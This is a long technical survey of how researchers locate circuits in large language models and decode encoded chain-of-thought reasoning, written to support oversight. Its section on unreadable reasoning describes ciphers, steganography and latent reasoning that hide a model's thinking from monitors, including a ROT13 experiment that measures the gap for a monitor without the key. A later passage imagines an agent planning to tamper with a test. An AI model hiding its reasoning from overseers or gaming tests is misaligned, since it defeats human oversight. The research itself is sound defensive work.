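# Finding circuits in large language models and decoding encoded reasoning: how hard each is and where research effort should go

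## The two tasks and what counts as completing them

Large language models are AI systems that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Their behaviour comes from a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the predictions are good, rather than from code written line by line, so their developers only partly understand them. This makes oversight difficult. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines the monitorability of an AI system as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Loss of Oversight*, which AISI published in May 2026, examines five sources of such evidence. Two of them bear directly on how a model reaches an answer: the network's internals, and the reasoning text that many models write before they answer.

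Mechanistic interpretability means finding the parts of a network that produce a behaviour and explaining how they interact. Researchers can also read the text the model writes, which is easy when it is in plain English but requires decoding when it becomes terse, garbled or coded.

### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all leading models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives out a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, set out the steps in between. The network first looks up each token in a table and gets back a vector, a long list of numbers that stands for that token. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, and every layer adds two contributions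 to each vector:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

Here hₗ is the vector at one token position after layer l, aₗ comes from the layer's attention heads, and fₗ comes from its MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward sublayer). The formula omits some details, such as the rescaling of vectors between steps. The running total h is called the residual stream. Because layers add to this total instead of replacing it, a result from an early layer can remain available to much later ones, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the residual stream as a shared communication channel.

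Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a "query" vector and compares it with a "key" vector from every position up to that point. The better the match, the larger the weight, with poor matches weighted near zero. The head then uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the "values". An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix. The units between the two matrices are the neurons.

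After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again (each run is called a forward pass).

The matrices are the model's weights, which stay the same across prompts. The vectors are activations, which the network computes anew for each input. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), compares the weights to a compiled computer program and the activations to the contents of a running program's memory. In this analogy, mechanistic interpretability is reverse engineering, and Olah expects it to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

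### What a chain of thought adds

A fixed stack of layers can perform only a limited number of operations one after another, so a model can't solve a problem in a single forward pass if it needs a longer chain of operations. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated upper bounds on this chain for Gemma 3, a family of models from Google. They broke the computation into elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and counted the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. In one pass, the chain is at most 4,490 operations long for the 1-billion-parameter model and at most 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The total number of operations is far larger because many run in parallel.

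Writing gets round the limit. Within a pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Once the model has produced a token, however, that token enters the next pass at the bottom of the stack, so a result from the top layer can feed a fresh run through all of them. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe the text as working memory for this reason. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the process as a formula:

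Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

M is the model, Sₖ is all the text so far, and ⊕ means "append". Nothing else carries over from one step to the next. (In practice the software stores some activations to save time, but these are ones it could recompute from the tokens.)

Levy and colleagues offer the analogy of solving a problem on a whiteboard when your memory resets every ten seconds and you can add only one word before each reset. You would write down intermediate results, but you might also do several sums in your head and record only the last, or use abbreviations that only you understand. You would need the board to solve the problem, but it would give anyone else a poor idea of how you solved it.

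How much the text reveals therefore depends on the task. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity to think out loud from the propensity to do so. On a hard enough problem, the model cannot reach the answer without writing, so the text must contain information it needs. On an easier problem, it may write out of habit, and the decisive step may happen only in the activations. They expect the text to be in ordinary language by default because the model first learned to predict human writing, but this is a tendency of current training that the architecture does not guarantee.

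### Features and circuits

Rai and colleagues define a feature as a human-interpretable property of the input that the model encodes in its activations. For example, a model might encode the token "dog" with features for "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". In practice, a feature is usually a direction in the space of possible activation vectors. Olah finds it unsatisfactory to require that humans can interpret features, because this excludes any that people do not understand, and prefers to define them as the independent units into which the activations can be split.

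Many neurons do not stand for a single feature. According to the superposition hypothesis, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists among the field's core concepts, networks represent more features than they have neurons by storing them as overlapping combinations of neurons. A researcher may therefore have to identify the features before tracing how they influence one another.

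A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a specific behaviour. Rai and colleagues describe the model as a graph and a circuit as part of that graph. The nodes were originally features, but later work also uses attention heads and other components, which avoids some of the trouble with superposition.

Their example is the induction circuit, which other researchers found in a toy model in 2021. It has two attention heads, which is about as small as a circuit gets. Given the text "Mr D urs ley was thin and bold. Mr D", the model predicts "urs". One head records, at the position of "urs", that the previous token was "D". At the second "D", a head in a later layer attends to the position with that record and raises the probability that "urs" comes next. The same mechanism continues other repeated sequences, including ones that weren't in the training data.

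### The forms unreadable reasoning can take

Encoded reasoning is written reasoning that the model can use but a human reader cannot understand as it stands. The mildest form is language that has become terse or drifted from ordinary usage. The taxonomy in *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* includes under this form ungrammatical compressed sentences, mixtures of human languages and invented jargon. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, gives the example of OpenAI's o3, whose reasoning used some terms in such non-standard ways that it amounted to a dialect. Drifted text looks odd, so a reader can at least tell that it needs decoding.

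A cipher goes further and replaces the symbols according to a rule. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and in which a formula gives each number from the ones before it. A program could add ten to each number it writes down, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract ten whenever it uses a number or reports the answer. The calculation would run as before, but anyone who took the written numbers at face value would misread the sequence.

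Whether such text counts as unreadable depends on the reader, and *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) measures that dependence. The experiment took reasoning from an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and encoded a growing share of the words in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. It then compared how useful the text was to a reader with the key and to a monitor without it. On the paper's scale, the gap between them rose smoothly from 0 when every word was legible to 1 when every word was encoded. There would have been no gap if the monitor could decode ROT13.

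With steganography, the text reads normally but carries a further meaning in details that seem arbitrary, such as which of two synonyms appears. The reader has to detect the message before decoding it, and the surface of the text gives no sign that there is one. Schulz also describes "alien reasoning", which uses familiar words for unfamiliar concepts, much as a proof in abstract mathematics would look to a layperson. A key would not help, because the reader would need to learn the concepts, and there may be no short translation.

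Latent reasoning has no text to translate. In a design called Coconut, the model's final activation vector goes straight back into the first layer without the model choosing a token, so the chain of operations that nobody can read grows with every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that if the vectors are unreadable, the limit for one forward pass has to be multiplied by the number of latent steps. The length of the unreadable chain therefore depends heavily on whether the intermediate states can be read. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a Google model that drafts many tokens at once and revises them over a series of passes. Its longest unreadable chain is 28.6 times as long as the comparable Gemma model's if the states between passes are unreadable, but only 1.1 times as long if they can be read.

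*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes text from latent states by how developers built the model. An intermediate step counts as language if the model learned to produce it from human-understandable data, and if developers have not since added new kinds of output or modified the model to treat the tokens as another type of data. Under this rule, a chain of thought that later training has made illegible still counts as language. The rule is deliberately permissive, and it separates two easily confused causes of unreadability: ordinary training, which can garble text without any change to the architecture, and new architectures, which can remove the need for text.

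### When each task is finished

An explanation of a circuit is complete when it predicts the effects of interventions. Someone who understands the induction circuit should be able to predict that disabling the head that records the previous token will make the model less likely to output "urs", and that disabling an unrelated head will not. The usual intervention is activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run. The predictions have to hold on new prompts of the same kind, because a diagram that fits only the activations on the prompts a researcher studied is still a hypothesis. Researchers choose how wide a range of prompts the explanation has to cover, and they should state that range.

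A decoding is complete when the translation preserves the reasoning steps that the answer depends on. Fluency is no evidence of this, because a translator, human or machine, could look at garbled text beside a correct answer and compose a sensible argument that the model never used. Korbak and colleagues suggest altering the chain of thought to see whether the answer changes. If the translation presents a passage as essential, corrupting that passage should affect the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose setting up cases in which the experimenter knows some fact about the computation, such as whether the prompt contained a hint, and testing whether a reader can recover that fact from the text alone. They add that even a perfect reader may fail some of these questions, because the text need not contain the answer. A failure should therefore count against a decoder only when the model's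 text contained the missing information.

These standards differ because a circuit explains how the model computes a behaviour, while a translation shows what the model was reasoning about on one occasion. In the Catalan example, the translation is finished once the reader has subtracted ten and recovered 1, 1, 2, 5, 14. If someone changes the written 15 to 16 just before the last step, the final answer becomes 44 instead of 42. A reader who has only the translated numbers cannot predict this, because the formula does not appear in the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note more generally that an intermediate state is a snapshot of a computation and may be far from an explanation of it. They also note that language models often imitate written human reasoning, so their text often lays out the method. In those cases, decoding provides some of the explanation that a circuit analysis would.

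Knowing the full induction circuit would not tell an overseer whether an AI agent was planning to tamper with a particular test. The overseer would need the content of the agent's reasoning in that run. Knowing the mechanism is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether the agent would do the same under quite different conditions.

### Five measures of effort

No single figure for "difficulty" would be fair to both tasks, since the work falls in different places. Five measures keep the parts separate.

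| Measure | Finding a circuit | Decoding reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up cost | Work before the first result, such as designing prompts and building tools that split activations into features | Work before the first result, such as collecting samples and finding the code or training a translator |
| Cost per case | Computing and labour for each further behaviour | Computing and labour for each further transcript |
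| Human time | Hours of skilled attention to interpret components and judge hypotheses | Hours of skilled attention to identify the code and settle doubtful passages |
| Share of cases covered | Fraction of the relevant prompts on which the explanation holds | Fraction of transcripts in which the translation keeps the steps that matter |
| Cost of checking the result | Interventions on new prompts | Edits to the text, and questions with known answers |

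Improving one measure can worsen another, even in a small piece of work. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated the depth of a network by hand, a new architecture could take several hours of careful effort. They then wrote a program that takes a few seconds, though they had to specify once how it should treat about 75 types of operation. Its estimates for Gemma 3 are roughly 28% higher than the manual ones. The program took more work to set up and its answers are somewhat worse, but each new case takes far less time and human effort.

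Set-up effort also depends on whether results apply to other models. Rai and colleagues observe that if similar circuits turn up in different models, insights from small models may carry over to large ones, but if not, each model will need a great deal of independent effort. Similarly, a key that decodes one model's private shorthand may be useless for the next model's. Human time should be counted separately because it limits use at scale. Schulz argues that monitoring during wide deployment has to run with little human involvement. The effort of checking results is the easiest to overlook. A translator that handles a transcript in a second saves effort only if people can find its errors without too much work.

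## How to locate a circuit in a language model

Researchers locate circuits by a fairly standard procedure. They pick one narrow behaviour, write pairs of prompts that differ in a single fact, and choose a measure of how strongly the model shows the behaviour. They then copy activations from one prompt's run into the other's to see which components matter, prune the rest, work out what each remaining component does, and test the explanation by intervening on the model. More recent methods trace features instead of whole components, but the steps are much the same.

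### Choosing the prompts and the output measure

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The activations on this prompt carry several kinds of information, including the language of the text, the fact that it is about a location, and the identity of the landmark. If a researcher set a component to zero and the answer changed, losing any of these could be the reason. So the researcher also runs "The Louvre is in", which changes only the landmark. A component whose activations are identical on the two prompts can't account for the difference between "Rome" and "Paris".

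The second prompt therefore limits what the experiment can find. Using an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate components that track the language. Comparing "is in the city of" with "is in the country of" would locate components that select which fact to recall. A researcher might wrongly treat a component as irrelevant because the chosen pair never varied what it does. With "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching would miss any component that makes the answer a country, since both answers are countries. The researcher would discover this only by trying pairs that vary something else and getting a different list of components.

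The usual output measure is the logit difference. A logit is a token's score before softmax, so here the measure would be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda prefer it because components add their outputs to the residual stream, and their effects on the logits roughly add up too. Effects on probabilities are less consistent, since adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. Accuracy is even cruder because it registers a component's contribution only if that contribution moves the right answer into first place.

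The choice of measure can change the conclusion. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment that patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, as it recalled facts. The paper's ratio for the importance of the subject's last token was 4.33 when measured by probability and 1.22 when measured by logit difference. With another way of corrupting the prompt, the figures were 1.74 and 0.77. The logit difference can also mislead, because general damage to the model can lower the wrong answer's score and look like an improvement. Checking each answer's logit separately exposes this, and extra measures take almost no compute once the model has run.

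### Patching one component at a time

To patch a component, the researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one component's activation with the saved one. The later layers compute as usual from the altered state. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, a study from Google DeepMind, write the effect as follows (in slightly simplified notation):

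I(n) = L(M(x | n ← n(x′))) − L(M(x))

Here x is the original prompt, x′ is the altered one, n(x′) is the activation of component n on x′, M is the model and L is the output measure. If the logit difference is 5 in the normal run and 1 after the patch, the effect is −4. The researcher repeats this for every component and averages each component's effect over many prompt pairs.

Copying from the altered prompt into the original, as in the formula, is called noising, and it tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising copies from the original into the altered prompt and tests whether restoring the component is sufficient for the behaviour. The two can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that receives both words raises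 the score of "Prize". If the altered prompt consists of random words, noising finds both the head and the neuron, because noising either one breaks the behaviour. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head gives the neuron "Nobel" but not "Peace".

Redundancy causes the opposite problem. If either of two components can perform the same function, noising one of them changes little. In real models, some "backup" heads become active only when a researcher disables the heads that normally perform the task. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original component seemed to have only 30% of its true effect. Patching several suspected components together reveals the redundancy, because their joint effect is much larger than their separate effects would suggest.

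### How many runs this takes

Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). That makes 5,120 heads, and the 80 MLPs bring the total to 5,200 components. Patching each component once for each of 100 prompt pairs takes 520,000 runs of the model, plus 200 ordinary runs to record the activations.

This gives a list of components but not the connections between them. To test a connection, researchers use path patching, in which the altered activation reaches only one chosen later component. With 5,200 components, there are up to 5,200 × 5,199 / 2 ≈ 13.5 million connections to test. The true number is slightly lower because heads in the same layer work in parallel and can't receive each other's output. Testing every connection on 100 prompt pairs would take over a billion runs.

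Those counts also assume that each patch covers all token positions at once. Testing each position separately, to find where in a 15-token prompt a component matters, raises 520,000 runs to 7.8 million. Patching individual neurons instead of whole MLPs requires far more runs. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, another 70-billion-parameter model. In practice, researchers start with coarse patches, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, and test finer ones only where these have an effect.

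### Attribution patching and when it fails

Attribution patching replaces most of those runs with an estimate. It uses the gradient of the output measure, which gives the rate at which the measure would change if each number in an activation changed slightly:

Î(n) = (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂L/∂n

The first factor is the change the patch would make, and the second is the gradient on the original prompt. One backward pass, a calculation developers also use to train networks, gives the gradients for all components at once. According to Kramár and colleagues, the method needs two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair. For the Llama example, that's 300 passes instead of 520,000 runs. Researchers then run the actual patches on the highest-ranked components to confirm their effects. Checking the top 50 on all 100 pairs would add 5,000 runs, for a total of about 1% of the exhaustive search.

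The estimate treats the network as linear between the two activations, so it fails where the network curves sharply, as often happens in attention. Suppose a head puts almost all its weight on one token, and the patch moves that token's relative score from 7 to −7. If the weight follows the usual S-shaped curve, it falls from 0.999 to 0.001, which is close to the largest fall possible. But the curve is nearly flat at 7, so the gradient there gives an estimated fall of only about 0.013.

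Kramár and colleagues identify a second cause of missed components. A component's direct effect on the output may nearly cancel its effect through later layers. A small error in either effect can then make the estimated total far too small. Their improved method recalculates the attention weights exactly, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes. It also repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking that layer's gradient each time to disrupt the cancellation. An 80-layer model therefore needs 80 more backward passes per prompt pair.

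Missed components are a bigger problem than false alarms because ordinary patching soon exposes a component that attribution patching has ranked too high, but nobody patches the ones at the bottom of the list. Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random groups of these low-ranked components. A large effect would show that the ranking had missed something, and small effects would put a statistical limit on what it could have missed.

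Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, offer a way to find doubtful estimates in advance. They trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to the patch, and measure that response with second derivatives:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Î|)

δ is the change in the activation, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure. The estimate is reliable if R is close to zero, whereas at about 1 the error may be as large as the estimate itself. Earlier fixes looked only at the curvature of the patched component, which turned out to have almost no correlation with the curvature that matters. Correcting neurons on that basis produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Zhang and Wang instead compute R for every component and apply a second-order correction to those with high scores. On Llama 3.1 8B, a five-step version of the correction cut the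 error by up to 82%. Their largest model had 9 billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to one of 70 billion.

### Pruning and testing the circuit

After patching, the researcher keeps the components with the largest effects and drops the others. To check that the selection still accounts for the behaviour, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use two standard scores. The first is faithfulness:

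faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

In this formula, m(M) is the output measure for the whole model, m(C) is the measure when every component outside the circuit is held at its average activation, and m(∅) is the measure when every component in the model is held there. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 because it can do the task alone. Completeness uses the same formula but holds the circuit's components at their average activations and leaves the rest running. Despite the name, its ideal score is 0, because the components outside a perfect circuit can't do the task.

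Keeping fewer components makes a circuit easier to explain but lowers these scores, because the circuit accounts for less of the behaviour. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the circuits researchers interpreted in an influential study of feature circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.21. A diagram of such a circuit may be correct about what it includes, but it leaves out most of what produces the behaviour. High scores can also mislead, because some heads consistently work against the right answer. A circuit that omits them can match the full model's performance even if it has only half of the helpful components. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

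Next, the researcher proposes what each part of the circuit does, based on which tokens each head attends to, what text activates each unit most strongly and which output tokens the unit promotes. To confirm this explanation, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a wider set of prompts that varies everything it mentions. When the researcher noises all the components outside the circuit together, the model should still show the behaviour.

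### Replacing neurons and heads with features

Neurons and attention heads are awkward units to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, notes that large components play many unrelated roles across different texts. Single neurons do too, as the superposition hypothesis predicts, so a researcher who knows that a neuron matters on a prompt still doesn't know which of its meanings was involved.

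A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to separate those meanings. Researchers train it on activations saved from the model. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of feature activations, and its decoder rebuilds the original vector from that list. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises active features, so only a few are active on any token. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept.

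This shows what a model represents at one point but not how an MLP turns one set of features into the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain that a feature before an MLP may affect a later feature through a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Researchers can measure that connection on one input, but the result may not hold on others. A transcoder avoids this by imitating the MLP. It takes the MLP's input and learns to predict its output through sparse features:

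loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁

TC(x) is the transcoder's prediction and z(x) is its list of feature activations. The first term penalises inaccurate predictions, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them.

Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how active it is, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output. An earlier feature's direct influence on a later one at the same token is its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. Only the activation depends on the prompt, so the dot product describes a connection that holds across inputs. In the same way, researchers can calculate how strongly each token in the vocabulary would activate an early feature. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "kowski", "owsky" and "chenko", so Dunefsky and colleagues inferred that it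 responds mostly to Polish surnames.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a model strengthens the same concept over several layers, a cross-layer transcoder can represent this as one feature instead of the chain of near-identical features an ordinary transcoder uses. The average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

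Researchers disagree about whether all this training is necessary. In Ameisen and colleagues' comparison, transcoders beat raw neurons by a wide margin, but Arora and colleagues object that the comparison should have selected neurons by their effect on the output, not by how active they were. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". With a better attribution method, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, and circuits of neurons were as small as circuits of features from sparse autoencoders. This is good evidence that locating a circuit doesn't always require a trained dictionary of features. It is weaker evidence that understanding a circuit doesn't require one, since Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

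### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others on a single prompt. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues first train a cross-layer transcoder and replace the model's MLPs with its features. This replacement model isn't accurate enough to stand in for the original. For an 18-layer test model, the best version matched the original's top prediction on only half of the prompts tested. Those prompts excluded any that the original predicted incorrectly or with very high confidence.

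They therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and token position, they add an error node, which supplies the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction. They also freeze each head's attention weights (its attention pattern) and the divisors that rescale vectors between steps at their values from the original run. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The construction guarantees this match however poor the transcoder is, so the match isn't evidence that the features explain anything.

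The benefit of freezing is that the connections between features become linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active the source is and w(s→t) adds up all the direct routes between them, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The input to any feature is the sum of its incoming edges. A researcher can therefore start from the output token and work backwards, asking at each feature where its activity came from. Some of these trails end at words in the prompt. Others end at error nodes, which have no incoming edges and no interpretation.

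Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes tracing only the 7,500 most influential feature nodes, partly because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory. Pruning then removes nodes that have little influence on the output across all paths. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues show graphs pruned to 236, 137, 55 and 27 nodes. A completeness score, which here measures the share of the nodes' input that comes from features and tokens rather than errors or pruned nodes, falls from 0.87 for the largest graph to 0.58 for the smallest.

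People do much of the remaining work by hand, labeling features by looking at text that activates them and grouping features with similar roles into "supernodes". Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made graph-building software available for popular open-weight models, so other researchers can skip some of the set-up, but they still have to interpret the graphs.

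### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, both within one forward pass, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

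In the graph, features for "Dallas" excite features for "Texas". Features for "capital" excite a group that Lindsey and colleagues label "say a capital", because its features promote the names of capital cities. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups both excite "say Austin", which promotes the answer. A shortcut also leads to "Austin" without the Texas step. So the graph suggests that the model reasons in two steps and uses a more direct association at the same time.

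Lindsey and colleagues tested this in the original model by suppressing one group at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Both results fit the graph, although suppression alone leaves some doubt about whether "Texas" represents the state's identity or just helps the model to answer.

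The swap is a stricter test. Lindsey and colleagues replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt and identified the features for "California". They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". General damage to the network would be very unlikely to produce California's capital, so this is strong evidence that a later step uses the state to look up its capital. The swap doesn't show how much of the normal answer comes from this route and how much from the shortcut.

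The interventions in these tests hold activations at fixed values over a range of layers, so some effects on other features within that range are certain to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which makes it harder to fit the interpretation to the results.

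Arora and colleagues found a similar circuit in a different model, using neurons instead of trained features. For a question about Dallas, their method selected 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They picked 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups like those in the Anthropic study. Changing a group's activity altered the model's top prediction for every group except "state", whose causal role therefore remains unconfirmed. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states instead.

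### Where attribution graphs mislead

Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. The graph therefore misses an essential step of the induction circuit described in the previous section. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that a head attends to that token because it followed "Aunt" before. A multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War produced a similar gap. The graph led from the letter B to the answer B without showing why the model chose 1945. When a task clearly needs more steps, a short, direct link like these suggests that the graph is missing some of the computation. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath,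 Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to explain attention patterns in terms of features and adds this information to the graphs.

Error nodes at least show where a circuit can't be traced. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace what triggered the refusal. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training.

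Inactive features are harder to notice because attribution graphs leave them out. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to decline questions it can't answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher needs to know that the "can't answer" features are off. The researcher can find them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", which activates them. Attribution graphs therefore don't entirely remove the need for paired prompts.

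Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Anyone who looked at a single prompt would have missed this, because the feature would be labeled "say during". Grouping features by hand only partly solves the problem, since different members of the group may be active on the next prompt.

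The most serious failure, which the graph doesn't reveal, is that a transcoder may learn to reproduce the MLPs' outputs through a different computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose true circuit is known. The cross-layer transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations, and its output still matched. The penalty on active features encourages this, because skipping intermediate steps leaves fewer features to activate. Cross-layer transcoders make graphs easy to read by merging repeated features, but they may also merge steps that are really separate. One check is to build a second graph with ordinary transcoders and see whether it shows the same circuit.

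Intervention is the more direct check, and Ameisen and colleagues' results are mixed. They altered features in both the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (identical directions would score 1). The differences grew considerably over further layers. Confirming a link between neighbouring steps is therefore only limited evidence for a long chain.

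Finally, a graph describes one prompt, and its features may behave differently on others. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, tested this on a mechanism that earlier researchers had partly worked out by hand. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the small version of GPT-2 assigns more probability to years after 11, using neurons whose effects depend on the starting year. An influential feature in the graph seemed to be part of this comparison, because it promoted later years and suppressed earlier ones. When the researchers tried about a hundred starting years, the feature promoted much the same large numbers each time, including 62 when the starting year was 90. They could not have distinguished this from a real comparison using only the prompt they had traced.

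## What changes when the model is very large

Circuit work takes more resources on larger models for two reasons. A larger model has more layers and represents more concepts, so researchers need more computing power to train transcoders and more storage for activations. It can also do more complicated things. Explaining these takes bigger graphs and more hours of reading, and still leaves more of the computation unexplained. A well-funded laboratory can buy computing power and storage much more easily than skilled reading time.

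### The Chinchilla study

In 2023, most circuit research used models about the size of GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues tried the same techniques on Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023). They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering subjects from high-school biology to accounting. When the models had to give the letter of the right answer, the 1-billion and 7-billion versions of Chinchilla scored 25% and 26%, about what guessing would give, while the largest scored 68%. The 7-billion version scored 32% when judged on the answer's text instead. It apparently could identify some of the right answers but couldn't match them to their letters, so researchers could not have studied that skill in the smaller models.

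Finding the relevant components was fairly easy. One forward pass is enough to calculate every component's direct effect on the answer's logit, because these effects add up. On average over 128 prompts, 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect. When Lieberum and colleagues patched all 45 from one question into another, the model mostly gave the letter that was correct for the first question.

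Working out what the components computed was harder. One group, the "correct letter" heads, attends to the letter of the right answer and raises its logit. The information these heads use to choose between letters fits into three dimensions without any loss of performance, and the researchers guessed that it represents a position in a list, such as "second item". They tested this by changing the prompts. Replacing the line breaks with semicolons made no real difference, but with random letters in place of A, B, C and D, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the effect. With the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, the model itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

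The explanation therefore holds for ordinary multiple-choice questions and only partly for slightly unusual ones. It also covers only the end of the circuit, because most of the earlier steps were not found. Lieberum and colleagues call the manual work very labour intensive but don't say how many hours it took. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay critical of the field, describes it as a months-long effort. Some of the difficulty may have come from using whole heads and MLPs as the units of analysis, a problem that features are meant to solve.

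### Computing, storage and the number of features

Methods based on features need a large investment before the first result. Three cross-layer transcoders give an idea of the scale:

| Model | Trained by | Features | Training tokens | Average features active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Goodfire | 589,824 | 100 million | 79 |
| 18-layer test model | Ameisen and colleagues | 10 million | about 3 billion | 88 |
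| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Ameisen and colleagues | 30 million | about 16 billion | 235 |

The last column partly reflects a choice, because researchers set the penalty on active features and can make it stricter.

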